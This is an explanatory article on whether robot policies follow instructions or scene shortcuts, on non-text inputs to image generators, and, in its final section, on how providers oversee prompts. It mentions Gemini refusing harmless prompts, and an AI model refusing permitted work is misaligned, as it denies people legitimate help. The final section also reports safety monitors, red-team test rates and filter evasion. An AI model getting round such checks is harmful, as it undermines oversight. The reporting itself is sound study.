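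Robots instead learned new movements from data recorded on other robots. π0.5 had only about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in homes, and 97.6% of the examples in its first phase of training came from other sources. Leaving out the data from fixed arms in homes, or from various robots in laboratories, made it significantly worse at household tasks. Gemini Robotics 1.5 enabled a two-armed robot called ALOHA to do tasks that had been recorded only on a different pair of arms, and vice versa. A humanoid could also use skills recorded on ALOHA, though their bodies are very different.

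*World Action Agent* (2026) warns that training a vision-language model on movements may also weaken the general understanding and reasoning it learned from the web. World action models start from predictions of how a scene will change, but they too need robot data to turn those predictions into movements.

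## Whether robots follow the instruction or the scene

In many scenes, a robot's success doesn't show that its policy needed the instruction. If every training recording of a table ended with the ketchup in the basket, a policy asked to pick up the ketchup could succeed using the camera picture alone. The picture is then a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data and lets a model ignore the intended input. Shortcuts are common in robot recordings because people usually set up one scene and record the same task in it repeatedly. Some tests do require the words, such as asking RT-2 to move an apple to the number 3.

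### How much the words can add

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, derived a limit on what a policy can learn from its instructions. With a for the movement, v for the camera picture and ℓ for the instruction,

$$I(a;\ell \mid v) = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The entropy H(ℓ | v) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone who saw only the picture would be about the instruction. H(ℓ | v, a) is the uncertainty left once they have also seen the movement. The difference, I(a; ℓ | v), is how much information the instruction adds to the picture for predicting the movement. Since H(ℓ | v, a) can't be negative, the instruction can add at most H(ℓ | v) bits.

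For an invented example, take a table with six objects on it:

| Target in the recordings of this table | H(ℓ given v) |
|---|---|
| Always the ketchup | 0 bits |
| The ketchup in 95%, each other object in 1% | 0.40 bits |
| Each of the six objects equally often | 2.58 bits |

If the target is always the ketchup, the instruction doesn't help a policy predict the recorded movement. If all six targets are equally common, a policy without the instruction can at best give each of the six movements a probability of 1/6. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the policy gives the recorded movement, so using the instruction can lower the loss by log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

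Even in a well-mixed set of recordings, the instruction adds less information than that on average, because one instruction covers a whole recording and the arm is visibly heading for one of the objects after the first moments. If the picture is consistent with all six targets for only the first fifth of each recording, the average is about 0.5 bits.

Xu and colleagues also show that when H(ℓ | v) is at most ε, the best policy without words has a loss at most ε higher than the best policy with them. They conclude that training will produce a policy that ignores language, but the bound shows only that training gives little reward for using the words. When two policies are almost equally good, which one training produces can depend on the model.

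In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found that robot policies differ in whether they follow the instruction or the scene. They trained several policies on the same two simulated tasks, each recorded from its own camera angle, and then swapped the angles. Some policies did the task they had seen from that angle in training instead of the one in the instruction. SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never made this mistake. Replacing the vision-language model inside SmolVLA usually made it worse, even when the replacement had the best scores on general benchmarks.

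### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a policy can do from pictures alone by training one version with instructions and one with the instructions hidden. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the version with them.

They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

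| Part of LIBERO | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three parts, each scene has only one task. In Goal, the same arrangement of objects is used for several tasks, such as putting a bowl in the drawer or on the stove. The results fit the bound well, because hiding the words seriously hurt performance only where the picture did not determine the task.

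These scores show that a shortcut was available, but not that a policy trained with instructions takes it. Lian and colleagues also trained policies on recordings of real robots and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look quite different. The policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while the same kind of policy with instructions scored 55.2%. Lian and colleagues present the failure of the policy without instructions as key evidence for the shortcut. But the gap suggests that the ordinary policy was making some use of its instructions.

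### Naming a different object in the same scene

A more direct test is to keep the scene the same and change the request. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with four policies in *Encoded but Not in Control*. For example, they replaced "ketchup" with "milk" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" when the milk was in view and within reach. In simulation, they used LIBERO's Object tasks, whose training recordings included all these objects.

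Two of the policies, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, are vision-language-action models. The other two, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, are world action models, which also learn to predict future images. The team counted an attempt when the robot clearly approached an object or tried to handle it:

| Policy | Attempts at the new target | Completed with the new target | Attempts at the old target | Completed with the old target |
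|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

Each scene contained six objects, so a robot choosing at random would have gone for the new target about 17% of the time. All four policies did worse than that. They had the motor skill, since they usually completed the old task successfully. All four scored above 98% on these tasks with the original instructions, so that score didn't reveal the problem.

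An earlier study, *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), found the same fault in policies given other feasible instructions in LIBERO's scenes. The worst policy, OpenVLA-OFT, went for the requested object in 4.7% of trials and completed the task in 0.4%.

*InstructMove* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, using scenes where the robot needs the instruction to choose between several possible actions. Across 100 such scenes, π0.5 could find a newly named target, so it doesn't always fail as it did in Jiang's tests. But it also frequently grasped something when the instruction was empty, was only the word "object", or named an object that wasn't there. The instruction therefore had more influence on which object π0.5 chose than on whether it grasped anything.

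### What the changed words do inside the policy

The policies in Jiang's study did react to changes in wording. The team replaced the nouns in the instructions with random ones, so a robot might be told to pick up a volcano and place it in an umbrella. On the Object tasks, π0.5 still completed the original task 96.6% of the time. An unrelated sentence lowered that rate to 64.9%. On the Goal tasks, where several tasks share one scene, an unrelated sentence lowered the rate from 98.0% to 11.7%.

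The drop on the Object tasks is hard to interpret, because a policy can be sensitive to its instruction without following it. The picture was enough to identify the task, so π0.5 lost no information it needed, but an unfamiliar sentence may have disturbed its calculation of the movement.

Jiang and colleagues then used probes, simple classifiers trained to read one fact from a model's embeddings, to look for the new target in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probes identified it almost perfectly from the embeddings of the instruction's tokens. This rules out the explanation that the policy loses the target's name along the way, but it is not very surprising, because those tokens include the name. A more informative result is that the scene could also be identified from the same embeddings. The instruction's wording didn't depend on the scene, so information from the camera had mixed into them.

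Training on the benchmark's own recordings seems to have strengthened this mixing. Before this training, the instruction embeddings in π0.5 grouped mainly by target. Afterwards, those in the middle layers grouped mainly by scene. The team also broke the embeddings into 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the target could explain, and how much only the scene could. From the second layer on, the target's share fell and the scene's share rose in all 12.

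They also estimated how much each input contributed to the movement, by adding up what attention carried from it. Robot state and camera images contributed most. The instruction's share was:

| Policy | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 (simulated two-armed robot) | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 25.6–27.9% | about 1.7% | 9.7% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 18.5–23.4% | about 12% | 13.5% |

Jiang and colleagues call these contributions weak, but a quarter doesn't seem very small for a ten-word sentence beside two camera images. π0.5 failed in simulation even with that share, so the direction of the influence may matter more than the amount. Jiang and colleagues caution that none of these measurements establishes what caused the failures.

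### Returning to a remembered place

A policy can also rely too much on the instruction and too little on the image. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the instruction the same, swapped the positions of the requested object and another object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six policies closed the gripper almost exclusively where the requested object had been in training, although the other object was now there. The sixth, π0.5, reached the requested object in 42 of 200 trials.

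That result doesn't show whether the scene or the instruction sent the arm to the old place. So Zhang and colleagues also left the objects where they were and asked for a different one. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the target of the scene's original task, as in Jiang's study. But π0.5 and its relatives π0 and π0-FAST mostly went to where the newly named object had been in its own training recordings, because the instruction had triggered a learned movement regardless of where the object now was.

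SmolVLA had been immune to the misleading camera angles in Gerigk's test, so a policy can resist one shortcut and take another.

The studies seem to disagree about π0.5, which mostly went for the old target in Jiang's test. Both results could be right if the old target often lay where the model had learned to find the new one, because an arm sent there by the new instruction would pick up the old target. Such overlaps occur in these scenes. In two of the five tasks with moved objects, Zhang and colleagues later had to exclude some grasps because the object had landed in another task's usual place.

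Zhang and colleagues went on to test causes by blocking parts of the attention in π0.5. The instruction can affect the movement by two routes:

1. The image tokens read the instruction, and the part of the model that generates movements then reads the image tokens. This route can connect a name with the object's current position.
2. The part that generates movements reads the instruction directly, without going through the image.

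With the stricter count, π0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy was therefore already using the object's current position, but the direct route usually overrode it. When the objects were in their familiar places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. Both routes then lead the robot to the same place, so training does little to favor one over the other.

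This is stronger evidence than the probes, because the team changed the calculation and saw the arm's behaviour change. It also suggests caution about one of Jiang's examples, in which π0.5's attention stayed on the tomato sauce when the request changed to BBQ sauce. Zhang and colleagues found that π0.5 barely connected the name "BBQ sauce" with the object's appearance, while the names of soup and butter did direct attention to the right objects.

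### Guidance for two routes

Classifier-free guidance can strengthen an instruction's effect on a robot, as it does a prompt's effect on an image generator. But the instruction also pulls the robot towards the place where it learned to find the object, and guidance strengthens that pull too. For alphabet soup, ordinary guidance lowered successful reaches from 21 to 5 in 50 trials. Most of the failures ended at the butter, which was now in the soup's old place.

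Zhang and colleagues instead measured the effect of each route separately. Let v now be the change that one flow-matching step makes to the movement. They wrote v_g for the difference made by letting the main camera's image tokens read the names of objects, and v_d for the difference made by the direct route. Their version of guidance is

$$\tilde{v} = v + 5\,v_g - v_d$$

The correction strengthens the route through the image and removes the direct one, without further training. On LIBERO's Object tasks with moved objects, it raised the rate at which π0.5 reached the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the rate at which it completed the task from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The correction did not help with BBQ sauce, presumably because there was no useful connection to strengthen.

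It also helped when the request changed, but it did not solve the problem. On the alternative instructions from *When Vision Overrides Language*, π0.5 first grasped or touched the requested object in 30.9% of trials, up from 17.7%.

### Changing the recordings or the training

The bound suggests that recording several tasks in each scene would help, but that is expensive. *CAST* (2025) instead adds instructions for other things the robot could have done in the same situation, along with matching actions. When extra objects made several actions plausible, a policy trained with these additions succeeded twice as often as an otherwise identical policy trained without them. The latter often wavered between the options.

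A policy trained on many instructions per scene can still memorize a location for each instruction and move there. Preventing this requires examples in which the same instruction needs different movements in different scenes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) adds such examples and trains on each one together with a counterpart that has the same instruction, so the policy must use the scene to tell them apart.

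Other methods keep the recordings and change the training:

- Xu and colleagues first train a policy on pictures alone, then freeze it and train a smaller part to adjust its movements to the instruction. They use different recordings for the two stages, so that the second can't just repeat what the first has learned.
- Lian and colleagues train the embeddings that determine the movement to help predict the instruction as well. This raised their score in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%.
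- Gerigk and colleagues attach a classifier that tries to identify the task from the image embeddings, and train the image network to defeat it. The picture becomes a less dependable clue, which makes the words more useful.

These methods can make better use of a small amount of information about language, but they can't create any. If a scene was only ever recorded with instructions about the ketchup, its recordings don't show how to respond to "milk" there. That information has to come from other scenes or from the pretrained vision-language model.

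### π0.7 and a fuller prompt

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence announced π0.7, a successor to π0.5 with about 5 billion weights. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe its main idea as a prompt that covers how to do a task as well as what to do. Apart from the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, the prompt can contain:

| Part | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Task | peel vegetables | The whole job |
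| Subtask | pick up the peeler | The next step |
| Speed | 8000 | Length of the recording in time steps, to the nearest 500 |
| Quality | 5 | A person's rating from 1 to 5 |
| Mistake | false | Whether the robot made a mistake in this part of the recording |
| Control mode | joint | Whether the commands set the joints or the position of the hand |
| Subgoal image | a picture | How the scene should look a few seconds later or at the end of the step |

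During training, the team left out parts of the prompt at random so that the model would also work with an incomplete one. Only 25% of the examples had a subgoal image, and 30% of those had no subtask text. The team dropped the speed, quality and mistake labels together from 15% of examples, and also dropped each one separately 5% of the time. In use, the software sets these labels to quality 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of the task.

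The labels make it possible to train on slow, clumsy and failed attempts. Without them, the model would learn a mixture of good and bad movements. In a laundry-folding test, adding lower-quality recordings could worsen a model trained without labels, while the one trained with labels kept improving.

The labels may also make the model rely more on its prompt. If the same kitchen appears in both careful and careless recordings, the picture no longer determines the movement, so the label adds information. In terms of the bound, including both kinds of recording raises the entropy of the labels given the picture. It doesn't necessarily raise the entropy of the object names given the picture. That depends on how many different tasks the recordings show in similar scenes, and π0.7's training data was large and varied.

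In two of the company's tests, π0.7 had to do the opposite of what the recordings showed. In one, it had to clear a table by putting the rubbish in a tub and the dishes in the bin, although robots in the recordings always did the reverse. In the other, it had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the team had only recorded robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both. It also did better with unusual descriptions, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and on sequences of three to six instructions in kitchens and bedrooms it had not been trained in.

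People could also talk the robot through a new job. Physical Intelligence's announcement *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot only partly succeeded when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person gave it one step at a time, such as opening the air fryer and then picking up the sweet potato. The team had not recorded this job, though a search of the data found two recordings of a robot pushing or moving an air fryer's basket. π0.7 could not have learned the whole sequence from its training data as a habit tied to that scene, so it must have relied largely on the instructions.

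These results show that poor instruction following is not inevitable in a vision-language-action model. They don't contradict Jiang and colleagues' study, which tested π0.5, not π0.7. That study also tested its policies after further training on a narrow set of recordings, whereas π0.7 did these tasks without that training. Nobody has reported whether π0.7 would keep its advantage after training on scenes that each appear with only one task. It is also unclear which change helped most with instructions. π0.7 differs from its predecessors in data, memory and prompt, and the published comparisons without labels cover skills such as folding laundry and making espresso rather than instruction following.

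Pictures account for part of the improvement. A separate image generator, built from BAGEL, can turn the current camera view and the subtask into an image of how the scene should look next. π0.7 then works out the movements that lead there. The generated images improved its results on unusual descriptions, and they were critical for moving food from the microwave to the fridge, where words alone were not enough to overcome the pattern in the recordings.

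## What words leave unspecified, and the inputs added beside them

Like π0.7, image and video generators have gained inputs other than text since 2022, because even a long prompt specifies only a small part of a picture.

### How much a prompt can specify

A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information. Each token of a prompt is such a choice, and CLIP's text encoder has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens:

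| Input or output | Calculation | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Label from 1,000 classes | log₂ 1,000 | 10 |
| CLIP prompt of 76 tokens | 76 × log₂ 49,152 | 1,180 |
| Black-and-white outline, 512 by 512 | 512 × 512 | 262,000 |
| Uncompressed colour image, 512 by 512 | 512 × 512 × 3 × 8 | 6.3 million |

Real prompts carry far less than 1,180 bits, because most sequences of 76 tokens are gibberish. If each token of ordinary English were as hard to guess as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens (a number invented for illustration), a full prompt would carry 380 bits. The figure for the image is also too high, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. But even a photo compressed to 50 kilobytes takes 400,000 bits, over 300 times the prompt's 1,180-bit limit.

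The entropy formula for robot instructions applies here too. With x for the picture and c for the prompt,

$$H(x \mid c) = H(x) - I(x; c) \ge H(x) - H(c)$$

The information in a prompt limits how much it can narrow down the picture, so one caption fits a vast number of realistic pictures.

The user doesn't have to supply most of the missing bits, because they record details like the angle of each blade of grass, and someone who asks for a lawn will accept almost any arrangement. The generator fills in these details from what it learned in training. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) similarly counts a caption as successful if different people can imagine the scene without getting its meaning wrong.

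Detailed captions can do that fairly well. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro described ImageNet photographs at length and Imagen 4.0 generated new pictures from the descriptions. The new pictures were consistently more similar to their originals than to unrelated photographs. That test is easy to pass, though, and a picture of a different brown dog would probably pass it. The details a caption omits matter when the user wants a particular dog, or wants it in a particular place.

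### Longer prompts and more specific ones

A longer prompt helps only if the extra words add facts. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) annotated a picture in detail and turned the annotation into four prose descriptions of increasing length, all covering the same objects and relationships. Qwen-Image recreated the picture about equally well from each. The researchers then supplied the annotation as JSON, a text format with named fields, with the coordinates of a box around each object and sometimes its depth. The recreated picture came closer to the original as they included more of the fields.

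That was a single picture, so the team also measured how much information captions contain about their images. For caption y and image I, they had a vision-language model calculate

$$\text{GPG}(y, I) = \sum_{t} \big[\log p(y_t \mid I, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

The sum runs over the caption's content tokens, and y with the subscript <t means the tokens before token t. Suppose the model gives "left" a probability of 0.25 from the preceding words alone and 0.8 when it also has the picture. Then "left" contributes log₂ (0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.7 bits. A phrase that repeats an earlier one is easy to predict without the picture, so it adds almost nothing to the sum.

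Chen and colleagues trained generators on 15 kinds of caption, keeping the pictures, architecture and computation the same. The final training loss fell roughly in a straight line as this measure rose, but caption length did not predict the loss. This is compatible with Lens's better results with detailed captions, since those captions added facts about each picture.

The prose descriptions added no new facts by design, so the experiment doesn't show that prose can't describe a layout. A sentence can give coordinates too, but people rarely write that way. Few would want to write JSON either, so the team trained a language model to turn an ordinary request into a structured prompt. The model fills in whatever the user left out. A user who dislikes one of these additions can edit its field, for example by changing a box's coordinates to move an object, and much of the rest of the picture stays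 the same.

### New words for particular things

Some things are hard to describe at any reasonable length. In *DreamBooth*, Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) gave Imagen a 26-word description of a yellow alarm clock, including the colour and position of the number three on its face, but did not get an image of that particular clock.

Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, dealt with this by adding a word to the model's vocabulary. Their method, Textual Inversion, needs three to five pictures of the subject:

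1. Create a placeholder word, S*, and give it the embedding of a rough description such as "cat".
2. Put S* into a simple caption such as "A photo of S*". Have the diffusion model predict the noise added to one of the pictures.
3. Adjust the embedding of S* to improve the prediction, leaving all the model's weights unchanged. Repeat 5,000 times, which takes about two hours.

With v for the embedding of S*, y for the caption and z_t for the picture at noise level t, the method looks for

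$$v_* = \arg\min_v \; \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c(y)) \rVert^2\big]$$

This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, applied to one embedding. A token from a list of 49,152 carries at most 15.6 bits, but the new embedding can be any vector of the right length, so it can hold much more detail than an existing word. The user can still put it in a prompt, such as "an oil painting of S*".

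Gal and colleagues compared Textual Inversion with human descriptions. They showed people four pictures of an object and asked for a caption of up to 12 or up to 30 words that would let an artist recreate it. The captions covered the most prominent features but missed finer ones, such as the colour pattern on a teapot. Using the captions also made it harder to put the object in a new setting, perhaps because a long description left the model less responsive to the rest of the prompt. But Textual Inversion captured a subject's general look better than its exact shape, and the model failed to place two learned subjects side by side.

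DreamBooth instead changes the whole model. Ruiz and colleagues captioned each picture of a dog "a [V] dog", where [V] stands for a rare token with little meaning of its own, and trained all the model's layers on these pairs. Training on a handful of pictures can make every dog look like this one, so they added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w_t \lVert \hat{x}(z_t, c) - x \rVert^2 + \lambda\, w_{t'} \lVert \hat{x}(z'_{t'}, c_{\text{pr}}) - x_{\text{pr}} \rVert^2\big]$$

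Here x̂ is the model's estimate of the clean picture. The first term compares it with x, a photo of the subject. The second uses x_pr, a picture that the original model generated for the plain prompt "a dog", so that "dog" keeps its general meaning. The factors w weight the noise levels, and λ sets the strength of the second term. Training takes about 1,000 steps, or five minutes on one processor.

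In a comparison on Stable Diffusion, people judged DreamBooth better at reproducing the subject 68% of the time and Textual Inversion better 22% of the time. They judged DreamBooth better at matching the prompt 81% of the time and Textual Inversion better 12% of the time. DreamBooth still made mistakes, such as changing a backpack's colour to suit its surroundings.

The ordinary noun in the caption turned out to matter a great deal. Ruiz and colleagues measured how similar the generated subjects were to the real ones:

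| Noun after the rare token | Similarity to the subject |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.744 |
| Wrong | 0.454 |
| None | 0.303 |

When DreamBooth fine-tuned a model on photos of a backpack labeled as a "can", some of the generated backpacks were cylindrical. With the right noun, the model could use what it had already learned about the class. For example, it could generate a cat from behind after fine-tuning on four photos of the cat's front.

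### Outlines, depth and pose

A new word identifies the subject but doesn't specify where each part of it should go. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet, which lets a user specify this with a second picture, such as an outline, a rough sketch, a depth map or a stick figure showing a pose. An outline can hold over 200 times as much information as a CLIP prompt (see the first table), all of it about position.

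The largest datasets for conditions such as pose had only about 100,000 examples. Retraining Stable Diffusion on so few could damage what it had learned. ControlNet therefore keeps the original weights fixed and trains a copy of about half the network beside them. For one block F of the network, with input x and the extra condition c, the output becomes

$$y_c = F(x; \Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c); \Theta_c)\big)$$

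Θ is the set of fixed weights, and Θ_c is the copy's weights. Z₁ and Z₂ are small layers whose weights start at zero, so at first the second term is zero and the model works exactly as before. These layers can still be trained, because changing their weights would change their output. The model keeps generating good pictures throughout training and then, usually within 10,000 steps, suddenly starts to follow the condition.

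Zhang and colleagues trained a ControlNet for depth on 200,000 examples in five days, using one consumer graphics card. People did about as well as chance at telling its pictures from those of an industrial model trained on more than 12 million images. However, the control was not exact. When the team supplied a map of where each kind of object should go and used a segmentation program to label the objects in the resulting pictures, the labels' overlap with the map was 0.35 out of 1, compared with 0.58 for real photographs.

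### Reference images

Training a new word or a new copy of the model for every subject is inconvenient, so many generators now accept pictures of the subject as input. Early versions lost detail. When Gal and colleagues gave DALL-E 2 a picture of an unusual mug, it generated attractive mugs without the original's distinctive details, probably because CLIP's image embedding had not preserved them. Later systems such as Qwen-Image, whose encoder also accepts pictures, can pass the generator more than a single embedding.

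The number of references a model accepts has grown quickly. In November 2026, Runway, which sells video generation tools and hosts other developers' models, added several models that accept multiple references. According to Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog*, MiniMax H3 Image accepts up to 16 references and Kling 4.0 Image up to 10. ByteDance's video model Seedance 2.5 Flash takes up to 10 images, 5 video clips and 5 audio clips.

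### Words, pictures and sketches on the same task

More information in the input doesn't always help. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) compared three ways to direct a robot rearranging things on a kitchen counter: an instruction, a photo of the finished arrangement and a hand-drawn sketch of it. To get enough sketches for training, they taught a network to draw them from the final frames of 80,000 recordings.

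The language, sketch and photo policies all worked about equally well in simple scenes. When the instruction was ambiguous, raters scored the sketch policy about twice as high as the language policy on placing things as intended. When there were distracting objects on the counter, the sketch policy scored 1.63 times as high as the photo policy on spatial accuracy. The photo contained the most information, but much of it was irrelevant, and a sketch could leave that out. These tasks suited sketches because a drawing of the final arrangement was enough to define success, while an instruction like "wipe gently" would be harder to draw.

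In the user study of *SketchFlex* (2025), participants were more satisfied with an image generation system that combined text with sketched regions than with text alone, both for image quality and for how well the result matched their intention. The system also recommended prompts and refined the sketches, so the higher satisfaction can't be attributed to sketching alone.

Pictures can even help when they add nothing to the request. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-WAM*, took a robot model that received only text and added a picture of the completed task, which an image generator had produced from the same instruction. On 11 tasks with a real robot, the success rates were:

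| Test | Text only | Text plus generated picture |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes and instructions | 77.3% | 87.3% |
| Extra objects in the scene | 47.3% | 74.5% |
| Reworded instructions | 66.4% | 80.9% |

The first difference is only 11 trials out of 110, but the second is large. The picture came from the instruction and random noise, so it couldn't add information about what the person wanted. The same request must have been easier for the robot model to use as a picture, with help from what the image generator had learned about the words. So poor results from text don't always mean the text lacked information.

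### Steering a generated world

Typing is also slow, which matters when a model generates video as someone plays. GWM Worlds 2, which Runway released as a research preview in September 2026, produces 24 frames per second, so each frame lasts about 42 milliseconds. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes an input in two parts:

- The lasting part contains a text description of the scene, its characters and its rules, such as how gravity works, along with a picture for the first frame.
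- The changing part contains actions written in free text, each with a start and end time and addressed to a character or to the scene. It also contains the camera's movement and rotation for every frame, as numbers.

The model generates each frame from the lasting part, the inputs for that moment, and a limited number of earlier frames. Actions can overlap, so one character can sweep leaves while another speaks.

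Users can't type a sentence in 42 milliseconds, so the demo assigns prepared sentences to keys. Pressing W might send "The character moves forward". This resembles the fixed lists that image generators used before 2021, except that users can assign any sentence to a key. Runway found that quality was better when people wrote the actions in advance, because they could describe more of the scene, including what would come into view when the camera turned.

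Camera controls, by contrast, bypass language. A smooth turn is a series of small numbers that a mouse can supply directly but that would be clumsy to put into a sentence.

### Solaris and the case against intermediate descriptions

Runway's *Solaris*, announced a few days earlier, generates a working computer screen in the same frame-by-frame way. Alaluf, Geyer and colleagues (2026) started from Runway's video model Gen-4.5 and trained it to use clicks and drags as conditions for the next frame. To make it fast enough, they taught it to generate frames in order and cut the denoising steps to a few. They then trained it on its own output so that errors would not build up.

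The mouse input specifies where the user clicked or dragged, but not what the action should do. A language model writes prompts that describe the intended effect. The same drag across an X-ray of a hand can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand, depending on the prompt.

Runway presents Solaris as an alternative to code. Developers normally have to turn a visual design into code before anyone can use it, and Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026) calls the result "a lossy compression of the space of possible interactions". Alaluf and colleagues support this with two tests. In one, leading language models tried to recreate 30 screens in code from screenshots, and all lost detail, especially with natural photographs. In the other, 250 people compared Solaris with interfaces coded by Claude Opus 5. They preferred Solaris by 62% to 25% for following the requested interaction and by 72% to 21%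 for natural behaviour.

This is a vendor's argument for its own product, and the tests favour that product. A web developer would insert a photograph as a file instead of redrawing it in code, so code's losses on photographs are weak evidence about real websites. The published examples of interactions include making objects float upwards and panning across a coastline, which suit a video model. Code can also make a button do exactly the same thing every time, an advantage the study didn't measure. Alaluf and colleagues acknowledge that Solaris still has trouble with legible text and long sessions, and that a convincing wrong answer would be worse than none in a shop or a lesson.

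The argument is reasonable about appearance, since code and prose both leave out visual detail. But Solaris still uses an intermediate description, with prompts in place of code.

### One input among several, or the one that combines them

These systems could mean that language is becoming one input among several. ControlNet supports this view, because it generated sensible pictures from an outline without a prompt. Its developers had removed the prompt from half the training examples so that it would learn to recognise what the outline showed. The sketch-directed robot took no text input, and newer 3D generators mainly take pictures.

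Language could also still select and combine the other inputs. When Zhang and colleagues gave ControlNet a prompt that conflicted with the outline's apparent subject, it could still use both, with the outline setting the shapes and the prompt changing what they depicted. DreamBooth needed an ordinary noun to make good use of its photographs. In GWM Worlds 2 the keys stand for sentences, and in Solaris a sentence determines what a drag does.

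The second view seems closer to the truth for general-purpose generators. A system with one job can do without words because its designers have already decided what each input is for. A user who supplies 16 reference pictures needs a way to specify that the coat comes from one and the room from another. Designers could provide a labelled slot for each role, but the roles would again be a fixed list, and users would soon want one that wasn't on it.

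Language can keep this role even if people type less, since a language model wrote the prompts in Solaris and the structured prompts in Chen's system. But the text is no longer the whole request, so a filter that checks only the text can miss what a reference picture adds. It is still uncertain how much combining these inputs depends on words. None of these studies tested this directly by giving people the same reference pictures with and without a text prompt.

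## What written prompts show and hide from an overseer

An overseer is anyone who needs to know what people ask a model to do, such as a provider's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. Text prompts make much of this job easy. They let an overseer read "a crowd outside a polling station, press photo" in a log without decoding it, search millions of entries for "polling station", and refuse a request before the generator starts. All of this is harder with an outline, a learned embedding or a list of mouse movements. But a log of prompts records only what people typed, and other things also help determine the picture.

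### Refusing a request before generation

Users of OpenAI's services create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI's new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). That is about 6,600 a second, so programs have to do nearly all the checking. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes three checks:

1. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policies and refuses it if it breaks them.
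2. A monitor, a separate model trained to reason about policies and the intent of a prompt, examines the text together with any pictures the user supplied.
3. The monitor examines the finished picture before the user receives it.

A log of written prompts is still useful after a conversation ends. Automated systems and human reviewers search past conversations for signs of biological misuse, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

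Providers can write their rules in the same language as users' requests. Suno, a music generator that added video in November 2026, blocks attempts to recreate specific artists, public figures or copyrighted works. Mediasat reports that users may name a film director as a style reference but may not depict the director. A list of forbidden names can't enforce that rule, because whether a name is allowed depends on how the prompt uses it. A language model can apply the rule roughly as a person would, with some mistakes.

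OpenAI tested Images 2.5 on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. These are some of the results for Sunburst, one of its two versions:

| Kind of content | Safe picture | Stopped | Unsafe picture got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

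Excluding attempts that ended in a safe picture, the safeguards stopped about 95% overall, but only 78% for wrongdoing. The gap may exist because nudity is usually visible in the picture itself, while whether a picture helps with a crime can depend on how someone uses it. The prompts were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't estimate how often ordinary users receive unsafe pictures. The previous generator let through 1.64%, and the improvement was not statistically significant. People can get around filters like these, and can get a model to produce concepts that its developers tried to remove.

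Text also lets auditors run a simple experiment by changing one word and comparing the results. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) did this in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, using pairs of prompts that differ in whether something should appear, such as a lamp on a desk. Where the generator allowed it, they started both pictures in a pair from the same random noise, so that only the wording differed.

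### Different words may reach the generator

In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature, because some of the pictures were inaccurate or offensive. Raghavan (2024) gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong, such as those that specified a kind of person or a historical setting. Gemini had also become far more cautious than intended and refused some harmless prompts.

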